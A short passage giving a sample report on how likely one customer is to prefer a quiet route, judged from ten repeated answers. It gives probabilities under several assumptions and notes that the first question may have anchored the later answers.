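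For QQQQQQQFFF, such a report could read: "One customer answered the same route question ten times in one session. The probability that they care more about quiet is 0.77 if we start by assuming they are equally likely to never repeat an answer out of habit or to do so half the time. It is 0.97 if the answers are independent. If the preference can switch between questions with probability 0.1, the probability that they care more about quiet at the end of the session is 0.26. We did not vary the first question, so we cannot rule out that it anchored the later answers. Before relying on the quiet route, we would ask again on another day, starting with a different question."
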